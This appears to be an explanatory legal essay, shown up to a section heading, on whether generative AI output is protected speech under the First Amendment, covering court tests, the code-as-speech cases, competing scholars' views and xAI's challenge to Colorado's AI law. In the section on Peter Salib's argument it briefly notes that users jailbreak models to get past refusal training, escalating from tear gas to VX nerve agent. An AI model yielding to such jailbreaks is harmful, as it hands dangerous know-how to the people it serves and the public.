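# AI Outputs as Protected Speech: First Amendment Limits on AI Regulation

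## How the First Amendment tests a law about speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging "the freedom of speech." The text names only Congress, but courts apply it to the states too, and most American law on artificial intelligence now comes from the states. This has led to a dispute over whether the amendment protects AI output, meaning the text, images, audio or video that a generative AI system produces in response to a user. Libertarian and free-speech writers, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue that AI output is expression and that many state AI laws must therefore pass demanding constitutional tests. Their opponents answer that a machine has no message to express, or that its output is more like a product than an opinion. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

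American judges work through a series of questions to decide whether a law violates the First Amendment, and an early answer can settle the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, describes the usual order. Judges first ask whether the law regulates speech at all, then whether the Constitution protects that kind of speech, and then whether the law applies because of what the speech says. The answers determine how strong a reason the government needs for the law, and the judge then examines the government's reason.

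Suppose a state bans chatbots from giving false information about a candidate in the 60 days before an election, and fines the company behind the chatbot each time it does.

### Coverage

An activity is covered if the First Amendment applies to it at all. Whether a particular restriction is constitutional is a separate question, so a court can hold that something is speech and still let the state restrict it.

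Under the First Amendment, speech covers the written and spoken word, photographs, film, video games, and conduct that carries a message, such as burning a flag in protest. It also covers editorial discretion, which is the choice of what to include, exclude and emphasize in a body of expression. It does not cover ordinary conduct. In a 1986 case, the Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem when officials enforced a general public health law against a building that happened to house a bookshop. Courts require at most a rational basis for such a law, meaning a reasonable link between the law and a legitimate purpose, and states rarely lose under that test.

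A chatbot's answer about a candidate looks like speech because it is made of sentences about politics, but it is hard to identify the speaker. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), the law professor Cass Sunstein starts from the premise that AI is not human, but argues that restrictions on it may still raise serious First Amendment issues if they affect human speakers, writers, listeners or readers. On that approach, the chatbot needs no rights of its own. The company that built it may have some, and so may the user who asked the question, who can invoke the listener's right to receive information regardless of who or what produced it. The discussion that follows assumes for now that the court agrees and continues to the next step of its analysis.

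### The unprotected categories

A state may punish speech for its content only in a "few historic and traditional categories," as the Supreme Court repeated in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. One category is fraud, a deliberate falsehood that cheats someone out of money or property. Another is defamation, a false statement that damages a person's reputation. A candidate who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A third is incitement, which means urging people to break the law when the speaker intends to cause immediate lawbreaking and the words are likely to cause it. The categories also include speech integral to crime, which helps carry out an offense, as when someone hires a killer.

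Courts keep these categories narrow. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal child pornography law because it covered images that only appeared to show the abuse of a child and involved no actual child. That ruling is relevant again now that software can make such images. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) cites an October 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Florida, agreeing with most courts to face the issue, held that altered sexual images of real children get no protection. Even within an unprotected category, the state cannot single out speech for the ideas it expresses. The Supreme Court struck down a St. Paul, Minnesota, ordinance because it covered only those "fighting words" that insulted people on grounds such as race or religion.

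Falsehood alone is not one of the unprotected categories. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honors, and six justices refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it is false.

The state cannot defend the whole of the invented law as a defamation statute, because the law also punishes false answers that are not defamatory. An answer that reports a made-up bribery conviction would be defamatory if the company had the necessary knowledge. But falsely crediting a candidate with a medal damages nobody's reputation, and a wrong answer about her vote on a farm bill is probably just a mistake.

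### Content, viewpoint, or neither

Next the judge asks whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic or message. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on the volume of music in a public park, applies for some other reason. A law is not content-based merely because an official has to read the speech to apply it. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that Austin, Texas, could treat billboards differently according to whether they advertised something located on the same site. An inspector had to read a sign to know how to classify it, but the rule did not single out any subject.

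Exemptions can subject a law to strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test to pass. Virginia limited the time minors could spend on social media but exempted services that consist mainly of news, sports or entertainment. According to the Congressional Research Service, a trial judge held that these exemptions distinguished speech by subject and applied strict scrutiny to the whole law.

Viewpoint discrimination, where the government treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses, is the most suspect kind of content-based rule. In *Chiles*, a recent example, a counselor who only talked with her clients challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" meant to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The justices held 8 to 1 that the ban discriminated against her views. SCOTUSblog reports that they sent the case back for the lower courts to apply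 strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

The hypothetical law is plainly content-based, because deciding whether a chatbot broke it requires checking what the chatbot said and about whom. It is probably not viewpoint-based, since it forbids flattering falsehoods as well as damaging ones. If it banned only damaging falsehoods, a challenger would have a decent argument that it protected politicians from criticism.

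### The levels of scrutiny

Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive method would serve that interest. Courts have accepted national security and the well-being of minors as compelling interests, at least in some settings. But the government usually loses, most often because a narrower law was available.

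Content-neutral laws, and most restrictions on commercial speech such as advertising, get intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest need only be important, and the law may burden somewhat more speech than necessary, but not substantially more. Under either test, the government must still show that the harm is real, not speculative.

So how does the invented law do? It depends almost entirely on what the court decided about AI output several steps earlier.

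If AI output has full protection, strict scrutiny applies and the state very likely loses. A judge would probably accept that honest elections are a compelling interest, but the state would struggle to show that the law is narrowly tailored. The state could instead publish corrections, leave that job to rival campaigns and the press, or ban only knowing lies about when and where to vote. It also already has laws against fraud and defamation, a point that the free-speech group FIRE makes against AI bills generally in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026). The law also covers honest errors and satire that the user asked for, yet it doesn't penalize a human canvasser who tells the same falsehood.

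If a court instead gives AI output less protection and applies intermediate scrutiny, the state no longer has to rule out every less restrictive alternative. The law's short window and single subject count in the state's favor, but the lack of any exception for innocent mistakes counts against it. The case could go either way, though *Alvarez* is a bad sign for the state because two of the six justices in the majority applied intermediate scrutiny and still voted to strike down the law in that case. Classing the answers as commercial speech would help the state far more, because misleading commercial speech gets no protection, but an answer about a senator's voting record does not offer to sell anything.

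If the First Amendment does not cover AI output, the state needs only a rational basis for the law, and it has one. The company could not object on free speech grounds, but it could still argue that "false information" is too vague to obey, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires fair notice of what a law forbids.

The same statute is almost certainly void if the First Amendment covers the chatbot's answer and almost certainly valid if it doesn't. That is why so much of the argument over AI regulation is about whether the First Amendment covers AI outputs.

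### When the law makes a company speak

Many AI laws only require a label, a warning or a public report. Lawyers call such requirements compelled speech. By default, a law that makes someone deliver a particular message counts as content-based and faces strict scrutiny. For commercial speech, a court may instead apply intermediate scrutiny or the even more lenient Zauderer test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under Zauderer, a required disclosure survives if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, concerns the company's own goods or services, reasonably relates to a sufficient state interest and is not unduly burdensome.

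Most disclosure laws survive once a court agrees that Zauderer applies, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. But it has become harder to get a court to apply the test. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since extended that argument to scientific disputes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation in 2019, but courts there have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because scientists disagree about the risk. Some judges would go further and limit Zauderer to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, which Sokhansanj and Arnold call a minority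 position.

They also suggest that judges are more lenient toward disclosures about how a product works than toward those that require a company to criticize its own product, though this is not a formal rule. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, drew a similar distinction for social media companies that must publish their moderation policies. The court wrote that while such policies "might be controversial, the fact that they are what they are is not."

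The invented state could instead drop its ban and require a notice. A notice that reads "You are talking to an AI system" is true and hard to dispute, so it has a good chance of being upheld if a court regards the exchange as commercial. A notice that reads "This chatbot spreads election falsehoods" would make the company repeat an accusation against itself, so a court would probably apply strict or intermediate scrutiny.

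### Suing over the whole law, or over one use of it

A company that the state has fined for a satirical answer can bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that the Constitution bars the state from applying the law to that answer. If the company wins, the state can usually keep enforcing the law against others. A facial challenge asks the court to strike down the whole law, often before the state has enforced it.

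Facial challenges are attractive to trade associations but hard to win. In speech cases, the challenger must show that the law is overbroad, meaning that its unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its legitimate ones. The Supreme Court tightened the procedure in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Judges must now work out everything the law covers, apply the right test to each use, and weigh the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones. For the invented law, they would have to consider not only the obvious case of a voter with a question, but also uses such as a tool for novelists or a shop's customer service bot that starts discussing politics. A challenger without evidence about these other uses may lose even if the law is a poor one. Someone else could still bring an as-applied challenge later.

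### Preliminary injunctions

Lawsuits take years, and an election may be over before the case ends, so challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks the law while the case proceeds. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, they must show that they are likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. They must also show that the balance of hardships favors them and that the order would serve the public interest.

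Courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable, so a challenger who is likely to win a speech case on the merits can often show irreparable harm too. A long delay in suing can weaken that showing. If the governor signed the invented law in January of one year and a company sued in October of the next, a few weeks before the vote, a judge may well ask what the emergency is. Courts have decided several challenges to state AI laws because of this kind of delay or a failure to show irreparable harm, and in those rulings the courts decided very little about speech.

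A court can deny a preliminary injunction without finding the law valid, and granting one is only a prediction that the challenger will win. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's law on disclosing AI training data, but Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he wrote that the company suing had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits." A temporary restraining order is even more provisional and normally lasts only days or weeks. Only a final judgment settles the matter in the trial court, and the losing side can appeal that too.

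### What the states have passed

The disputed laws raise different questions under these tests. Deepfake bans restrict realistic fake images, audio or video, often of candidates or in sexual material, so the dispute is over whether the bans are content-based and whether the material falls into an unprotected category. Labeling and training-data disclosure requirements raise the question of compelled speech. For anti-discrimination duties, the question is largely whether the First Amendment applies, because a state can say it is regulating decisions about jobs or loans, not expression. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* describes Colorado's 2024 law, which imposed transparency, monitoring and anti-discrimination duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems. Legislators have since cut the law back sharply.

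Chatbot rules combine different kinds of requirements. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots and similar products in the first half of the year. Most build on earlier California and New York laws, which require a warning that the chatbot is not human and steps against risks such as self-harm. A warning alone raises the Zauderer question. FIRE criticizes a proposal to stop developers from training chatbots to offer "emotional support," which would regulate the content of the answers themselves. Other laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans. Illinois has added independent audits, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a trade association's summary.

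Published counts of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 differ. Thierer and Kevin Frazier, writing for the R Street Institute, cite the National Conference of State Legislatures in saying that states proposed over 1,200 AI bills and passed more than 180. MultiState's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, lists 1,208 introduced and 145 enacted. Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, counts 159, plus 37 on data centers. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, count roughly 100.

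Definitions probably explain much of the gap. MultiState's count includes study committees, budget items and self-driving cars, which have little to do with speech. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) started from an earlier MultiState total of 136 and found 26 laws that directly regulated AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* looked only at bills that could affect private-sector AI and found 210, of which about 20 passed. Neither figure is a count of speech laws, and both might leave out a deepfake statute aimed at users. Still, far fewer than 1,200 AI bills could end up in a First Amendment case.

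The body of state AI law is still growing. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states this year. Brennen had counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025.

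## The case that AI outputs are protected speech

The oldest precedents used to argue that AI output is protected speech come from a 1990s dispute over encryption. The federal government controlled exports of strong encryption software much as it controlled arms exports, and it treated posting such software online as exporting it.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student in mathematics and wanted to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the program's source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, was expression. The government's license requirement for publishing it was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The judges added that much software is not expressive. The full court later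 withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has held up better. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it also said the government could regulate what code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

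Establishing that the First Amendment covers something can do little to protect it from regulation. Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, and a federal copyright law banned the distribution of such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding Corley to post it or link to it. The judges reasoned that DeCSS both conveyed information to programmers and unlocked DVDs, and that Congress had targeted only the unlocking. They therefore treated the law as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

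None of these cases settles the First Amendment status of a language model. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training produces and the model uses to generate its responses. No programmer writes them, and nobody can read them the way Junger's students could read a program, so the reasoning in *Junger* applies poorly to them. A developer could still argue that publishing weights conveys information to other researchers.

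A state that fines a company over a chatbot's answer about an election is regulating the model's output, not its source code or weights. *Corley* lets the state regulate what a program does, but a chatbot's function is to write sentences. A court still has to decide whether those sentences are speech and, if they are, whose rights are at stake.

### The developer

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) gave one of the first full answers to whether generative AI output is protected speech. Like Sunstein, they focus on the people involved rather than the program, which has "no self to express." Those people are the developer who built the program, the user who writes the prompt and the listener who reads the result, who is often the user.

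The developer's claim rests on editorial discretion. Volokh and colleagues compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher, who might not write the articles but hires the reporters and sets the procedures they follow. The AI company similarly chooses the training data and uses human feedback to adjust the model's answers.

The classic precedent is *Hurley* (1995). The organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade let almost anyone march but turned away a gay, lesbian and bisexual group, and the Massachusetts courts ordered them to admit it under a state anti-discrimination law. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the organizers, holding that a parade is expression and that its organizers may choose what goes into it even if they have no single clear message. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the majority applied the same idea to social media companies that remove or demote posts under their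 own content standards.

Barthold (2026), writing for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, makes the current version of this case in *AI + 1A*. Barthold concedes that the passage on editorial discretion in *Moody* wasn't necessary to the ruling, but points out that a majority of the justices joined it in order to guide the lower courts. Barthold argues that an AI company edits when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and builds guardrails that block certain answers. The main example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. Barthold argues that people were angry at Google because they understood the images as opinions that Google controlled, and notes that Google soon changed course. The episode shows that a developer can steer AI output and that the public holds the developer responsible for it. But this doesn't show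 that the output is an opinion, because people also hold carmakers responsible for brakes, which don't express opinions.

Volokh and colleagues are less sure about developers. They worry that the argument would protect too much, since a company's hiring and budget decisions also influence its speech, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of those decisions. The people at an AI company never see most of what its model writes, and couldn't have predicted some of it. Dan Burk, whom they cite, compares AI output to patterns in clouds, which people may find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. Volokh and colleagues answer that developers train models to produce output people can understand, while nobody designs clouds for that purpose. Still, they call the developer's claim potentially hard, and another law professor, Peter Salib, rejects it outright.

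### What *Moody* left open

Critics point to a limit in *Moody*, where the majority said that it was not dealing with "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online." *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026), a paper for the conservative America First Policy Institute, argues that this limit matters for AI because chatbots mainly generate responses to what users type. If a chatbot works more like a tool than a speaker, its developer may have a weaker claim to protection.

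Barthold answers a closely related point in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence, though not that sentence directly. Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. A federal judge in Florida drew on that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* when she declined, early in the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

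Barthold replies that the parade organizers in *Hurley* would have had the same protection if they had let everyone march. Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. If a human made some choice anywhere along the chain, Barthold wants courts to ask only whether the end product is expressive, not to decide how much human choice is enough.

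This test is very easy to meet, because some human choice lies behind every machine. The developer's contribution therefore barely matters, and the argument depends on the output's value to its readers.

The word "solely" weakens Thayer's reading of *Moody*, however, because the big chatbots don't just give users whatever they seem to want. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which Elon Musk's AI company filed against Colorado, quotes standing instructions to its chatbot, Grok. They include a content standard that a person chose, which tells Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

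But the same complaint contains an example that helps Thayer. A blogger told four chatbots that he needed gas for his car and that the station was 100 feet away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Grok said to drive and the other three said to walk, which xAI presents as a sign of "eco-bias" in its competitors' programming. It seems much more likely that the other three got the question wrong. Chatbots make many mistakes that nobody at the company chose, and such mistakes are poor examples of editorial discretion.

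### The user and the listener

Volokh and colleagues think courts may never need to settle the developer's rights, because the people who use AI have rights of their own. Many users are preparing to speak when they ask a chatbot to draft an op-ed, fill a gap in a speech or research a subject they plan to write about. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to record police officers in public, reasoning that a recording lets people tell others what happened. Volokh and colleagues argue that AI, like a camera, helps its user speak without being a speaker itself, and they compare choosing a prompt to choosing what to record.

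That argument works well for a user who publishes the result, but it is harder to apply to a teenager who talks privately with a companion chatbot. The teenager's better claim is the listener's right, which Volokh and colleagues and Barthold both regard as the strongest argument for protection.

The key case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted to receive the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, but a federal law required the Post Office to hold such "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the card requirement because it burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights. The Court didn't have to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send the magazine. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Court relied heavily on consumers' interest in information when it struck down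 a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. Volokh and colleagues argue that readers can get at least as much from an AI program as from advertisements and foreign propaganda. They add that people surely have a right to read Aristotle, even though courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights.

Volokh and colleagues say that a state law barring AI programs from criticizing the government or discussing abortion would keep citizens from hearing arguments they might find persuasive, whoever or whatever composed them. Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) against the possible reply that people only have a right to whatever information remains after the state has regulated the AI company. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller strictly liable for the contents of every book in the shop. A bookseller under that threat would stock fewer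 books, and the public would have less to read.

An obvious objection to relying on the right to hear is that the *Peking Review* and Aristotle's works were written by people. Barthold acknowledges that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone's right to speak, but cites other opinions that treat hearing as valuable in itself. *Lamont* is the closest precedent because the sender may have had no First Amendment rights. However, it doesn't settle whether the right to hear covers material with no human author, which the justices had no reason to consider in 1965.

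Relying on listeners also creates a problem for opponents of regulation, because listeners have an interest in knowing whether a person or a machine wrote something. Volokh and colleagues allow that some disclosure requirements for AI may be constitutional. Barthold is much more hostile to them. A Florida bill that died in the 2026 session would have required a companion chatbot to remind minors that it was not human, at the start of each conversation and every hour after that. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to such rules and thinks hourly reminders would be too burdensome even under a lenient test, though "maybe one disclosure a week would be acceptable."

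Even Barthold would allow some state regulation. He thinks states could forbid chatbots from posing as licensed doctors and could probably stop them from urging children toward suicide. California requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and Barthold thinks this requirement could survive strict scrutiny but a requirement to end the conversation should not. A New York bill that would bar chatbots from giving substantive legal or medical advice is the hardest of these measures to defend, because it would also stop them from explaining a statute or listing treatment options.

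### Thierer's version

The R Street Institute, Thierer's think tank, made its speech argument in an April 2026 essay, *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China*. The essay draws on testimony by Thierer and by Greg Lukianoff, who heads FIRE. Lukianoff claims that AI systems "are made of speech" because they consist of words and numbers, so any attempt to control their output raises free speech concerns from the start.

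The essay accepts that people can use AI for fraud, extortion, defamation and stalking. It argues that the government should "go after fraud as fraud" and defamation as defamation, and it opposes broadly supervising in advance what AI may say. Its leading example of such supervision is Colorado's anti-discrimination law. R Street argues that the law pushes developers to train models around the government's idea of fairness instead of around truth.

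The "made of speech" claim is the weakest part of this argument. Forged checks also consist of words and numbers, and *Corley* shows that a court can call something speech and still uphold a limit on what it does. The distinction between punishing a wrong and supervising speech in advance is stronger, but existing law may not cover every wrong. For example, a politician's defamation claim depends on what the speaker knew, and a company may know nothing about a false statement its chatbot made to one user.

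Free speech is also only part of Thierer's case against state AI laws. Thierer's September 2025 testimony to Congress relies mainly on interstate commerce and federal preemption, Congress's power to override state law. Developers offer the same model across the country, so one state's rules can affect everyone, and Thierer wants Congress to set a national policy instead. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI output is speech, so it could also apply to safety audits and other rules that have little to do with expression. But Congress would have to pass a law, and in April 2026 Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) reported in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that efforts to pass one had failed so far.

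Thierer also supports "right to compute" laws. The leading example is Montana's 2025 law, which describes government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources as infringing rights to property and free expression. The government must show that any such restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In effect, Montana has written strict scrutiny into a statute, and a challenger need not first prove that AI output is speech. But the law binds only governments in Montana, and a later legislature could repeal it.

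A Minnesota bill would exclude AI from the free speech clause of the state constitution. Barthold calls it "a performance piece," because a state can't narrow First Amendment protections by amending its own constitution.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

The most ambitious use of these arguments so far is *xAI v. Weiser*, which xAI filed against Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026. (The company has also sued California over training-data disclosure and Minnesota over a ban on AI "nudification" tools.) The Colorado suit challenged SB 24-205, a 2024 law that had not yet taken effect. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" and to disclose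 how they managed the risk. According to xAI, the penalty is $20,000 per violation.

xAI's main speech claim is that this duty of care would compel it to change what Grok says. The company argues that it would have to retrain the model, add guardrails or alter the training data to comply. For example, one published technique for reducing bias would add "she worked as an engineer" to a dataset that contains "he worked as an engineer." xAI says that Grok would then have to express Colorado's views on race and fairness, and that users would lose the answers it would otherwise have given. It also calls the law content-based, because the duty applies to output about job applications but not about protein folding. xAI separately challenges the disclosure rules as compelled speech.

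xAI argues that the law discriminated by viewpoint because its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." In xAI's view, Colorado was punishing unequal results it disliked while allowing those it favored.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 with a different theory, that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the claim is that liability for unequal results forces companies to consider race and sex in order to avoid those results, and that the diversity exemption lets companies discriminate. xAI also makes an equal protection claim. If either won on that ground alone, the court would not have to decide whether AI output is speech.

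Colorado has not yet had to answer the speech claims in court. Its best defense is probably that SB 24-205 regulated discriminatory decisions. The law would not have applied to anything Grok wrote about affirmative action until somebody used that output in deciding whom to hire or lend to. Even then, it reached only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. The Supreme Court has explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech. Barthold, a critic of AI regulation, agrees that a state could ban the use of a language model for racially discriminatory hiring.

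On this view, the content claim is weak because every employment law singles out employment. The viewpoint claim is also weak, because the exemption depended on what a company did with its pool of applicants, not on its opinions about diversity. *Hurley* is the best answer to this defense, because Massachusetts was also enforcing an anti-discrimination law. But Massachusetts was changing the content of a parade, which is little like a credit score that a bank's software reads.

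The defense is less convincing for a company like xAI than for the bank. xAI sells a general-purpose model and doesn't decide who gets the loan. Retraining that model to satisfy Colorado could also change answers unrelated to lending. Even if the duty of care regulates conduct, a duty to publish a statement is still compelled speech, so Colorado would have to defend the disclosure rules separately.

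No court has considered these arguments, because the parties agreed to pause the case. A magistrate judge entered the order on April 27, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The attorney general may not begin enforcement over any violation that occurs before the court rules on a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after that ruling. xAI must ask for the injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law. The judge granted the pause because nobody opposed it and it would save the parties money and the court time. xAI did not have to show that it was likely to win, as it would for a preliminary injunction, so the order is not a ruling on the merits and is no evidence that the law violated the First Amendment.

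Colorado then replaced the law on May 14 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new statute, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The April order also covers it, because the parties had included any replacement enacted that session. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes the new law as narrower. It applies when a system processes personal data and its output materially influences an important decision about someone. The business using the system must give notice beforehand. If the decision is unfavorable, the business must explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask how to correct inaccurate data.

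The rules were still in draft on October 26. That day, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the final version would arrive only shortly before the law took effect. As of November 16, the docket showed no motion for a preliminary injunction and no ruling on the merits.

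If xAI goes ahead with its lawsuit, it will have to rewrite much of its complaint because the legislature has repealed provisions it challenged. A compelled speech claim against the new notice requirements would be harder to win. A bank that must tell a rejected borrower what part its software played in the decision is giving facts about its own service, which is close to what the Zauderer test allows.

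## The case that AI outputs are unprotected or less protected

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib makes the most detailed case against treating AI output as protected speech. He argues that governments need to limit what AI systems say to prevent disasters, and that the First Amendment allows this because nobody is speaking when a model generates text.

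### Why safety rules would target output

Salib worries about models that could help someone make a pandemic virus or attack a power grid. He thinks rules for a model's code or training data wouldn't work, because nobody can tell from either one whether the model will be safe. So the regulator has to test what the model produces after it has been trained, and impose consequences if the answers are dangerous.

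The rules would also have to cover some answers that aren't very dangerous. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users "jailbreak" them with prompts that get around the training. If a model readily explains how to make tear gas, some user may get it to explain how to make VX, a nerve agent. Salib therefore wants a "buffer zone" of regulated output around the worst material.

A ban on instructions for VX might survive strict scrutiny, but a buffer zone that also covers tear gas and rat poison would be hard to defend because it may restrict more speech than necessary. The incitement test fits even less well, because it requires an intent to cause imminent lawbreaking, and the developer usually intends the opposite. These problems show how full protection might make regulation harder, but they are no reason to think that AI output isn't speech, and Salib needs a separate argument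 for that claim.

### Who is speaking?

Salib first argues that AI outputs are not the developer's speech. Someone who builds a political bot chooses a message and works to keep the bot on it, whereas OpenAI's engineers wanted a program that could say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, a beetle its engineers probably have no opinion about. It will also say things they disagree with. Developers do train models to be helpful and polite, but what a child says isn't the parents' speech just because they taught the child to be kind.

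Defenders of protection point to video games, which are protected even though nobody scripts everything that happens in them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, reasoning that games communicate ideas as books and films do. Salib replies with the example of *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border inspector for a totalitarian state. Its designer can let the software generate some encounters, but they have to fit the story or the game loses its message, and a general-purpose chatbot has no such story.

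This reply is convincing for the rootworm example but less so when a developer has given the model a narrower role. A companion chatbot that plays a fictional queen is quite like a character in a game, and xAI's standing instructions to Grok about politically incorrect claims express a view about how to discuss politics. Salib would say that such instructions set general values and leave nearly all the content open. That is true, but it could also be said of the instructions many newspapers give their columnists.

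Salib also argues that a model's output is not the user's speech. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. If a friend had written it, the poem would be the friend's speech, and Salib sees no reason to treat it as the user's speech when a model writes it instead. A user who then posts the poem adopts it as her own speech. Salib's safety rules would stop models from producing dangerous text, but they need not punish anyone for publishing text that a model had already produced. The best objection is Volokh and colleagues' comparison with a camera, since a ban on recording the police also takes effect before anyone has published anything.

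An AI model has no constitutional rights. In 1983 a federal appeals court rejected the claim that Blackie, a talking cat, had a right to free speech, and few people in this debate think today's AI systems are different. Salib argues that the company behind the model can't claim protection for words that none of its people spoke either, since corporations have speech rights only because the people in them do. This argument adds little to the case, because it fails if the developers or users were speaking after all.

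### Salib's two weaker categories

Salib doesn't want to leave AI output with no protection at all. He proposes two categories that the First Amendment covers less strictly.

Some speech comes from a speaker who has no rights but is addressed to listeners who do. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist to whom the government had refused a visa. The Supreme Court agreed that the refusal affected the professors' First Amendment rights but upheld it because the government had a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California bar journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. Salib concludes that a state could regulate AI output for any honest and legitimate reason, without showing that a narrower law would fail.

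Intermediate scrutiny applies to restrictions on the other category, tools for speech such as loudspeakers and word processors. Salib relies on a 1986 case in which the Court let the city of Renton, Washington, restrict where adult cinemas could operate because the city was trying to prevent crime, not suppress the films' ideas. An official would have to read a chatbot's answer to know whether it explained how to build a weapon, but a law against such answers would be aimed at the weapon rather than at any idea in the answer.

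Under either category, Salib expects rules against help with weapons or hacking to survive fairly easily. Rules against deception would need more care, since they should apply only to factual claims, not opinions. Bans on racist output would be the hardest to defend because they single out a viewpoint. Salib suggests that cautious lawmakers instead ban all threats, or require automated decisions to be fair and accurate in general.

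The listener category depends heavily on *Mandel*, but Sunstein reads that case much more narrowly, saying the government won because it has unusual power to keep foreigners out of the country. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court blocked the deportation of a union organizer who was already in the United States and so had speech rights. But the Court decided *Bridges* largely on the meaning of the deportation statute and the unfairness of the hearing. *Pell* doesn't help much either, because courts give prison officials a lot of leeway and the journalists could still write to prisoners.

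In *Lamont*, the case about the *Peking Review*, the Court struck down even a slight burden on a reader without relying on any right of the sender. That result is hard to reconcile with a test that any legitimate reason would satisfy. Salib's second category is easier to defend, although the Renton ordinance only restricted where cinemas could operate, not which films they could show.

### Does speech need a speaker who means it?

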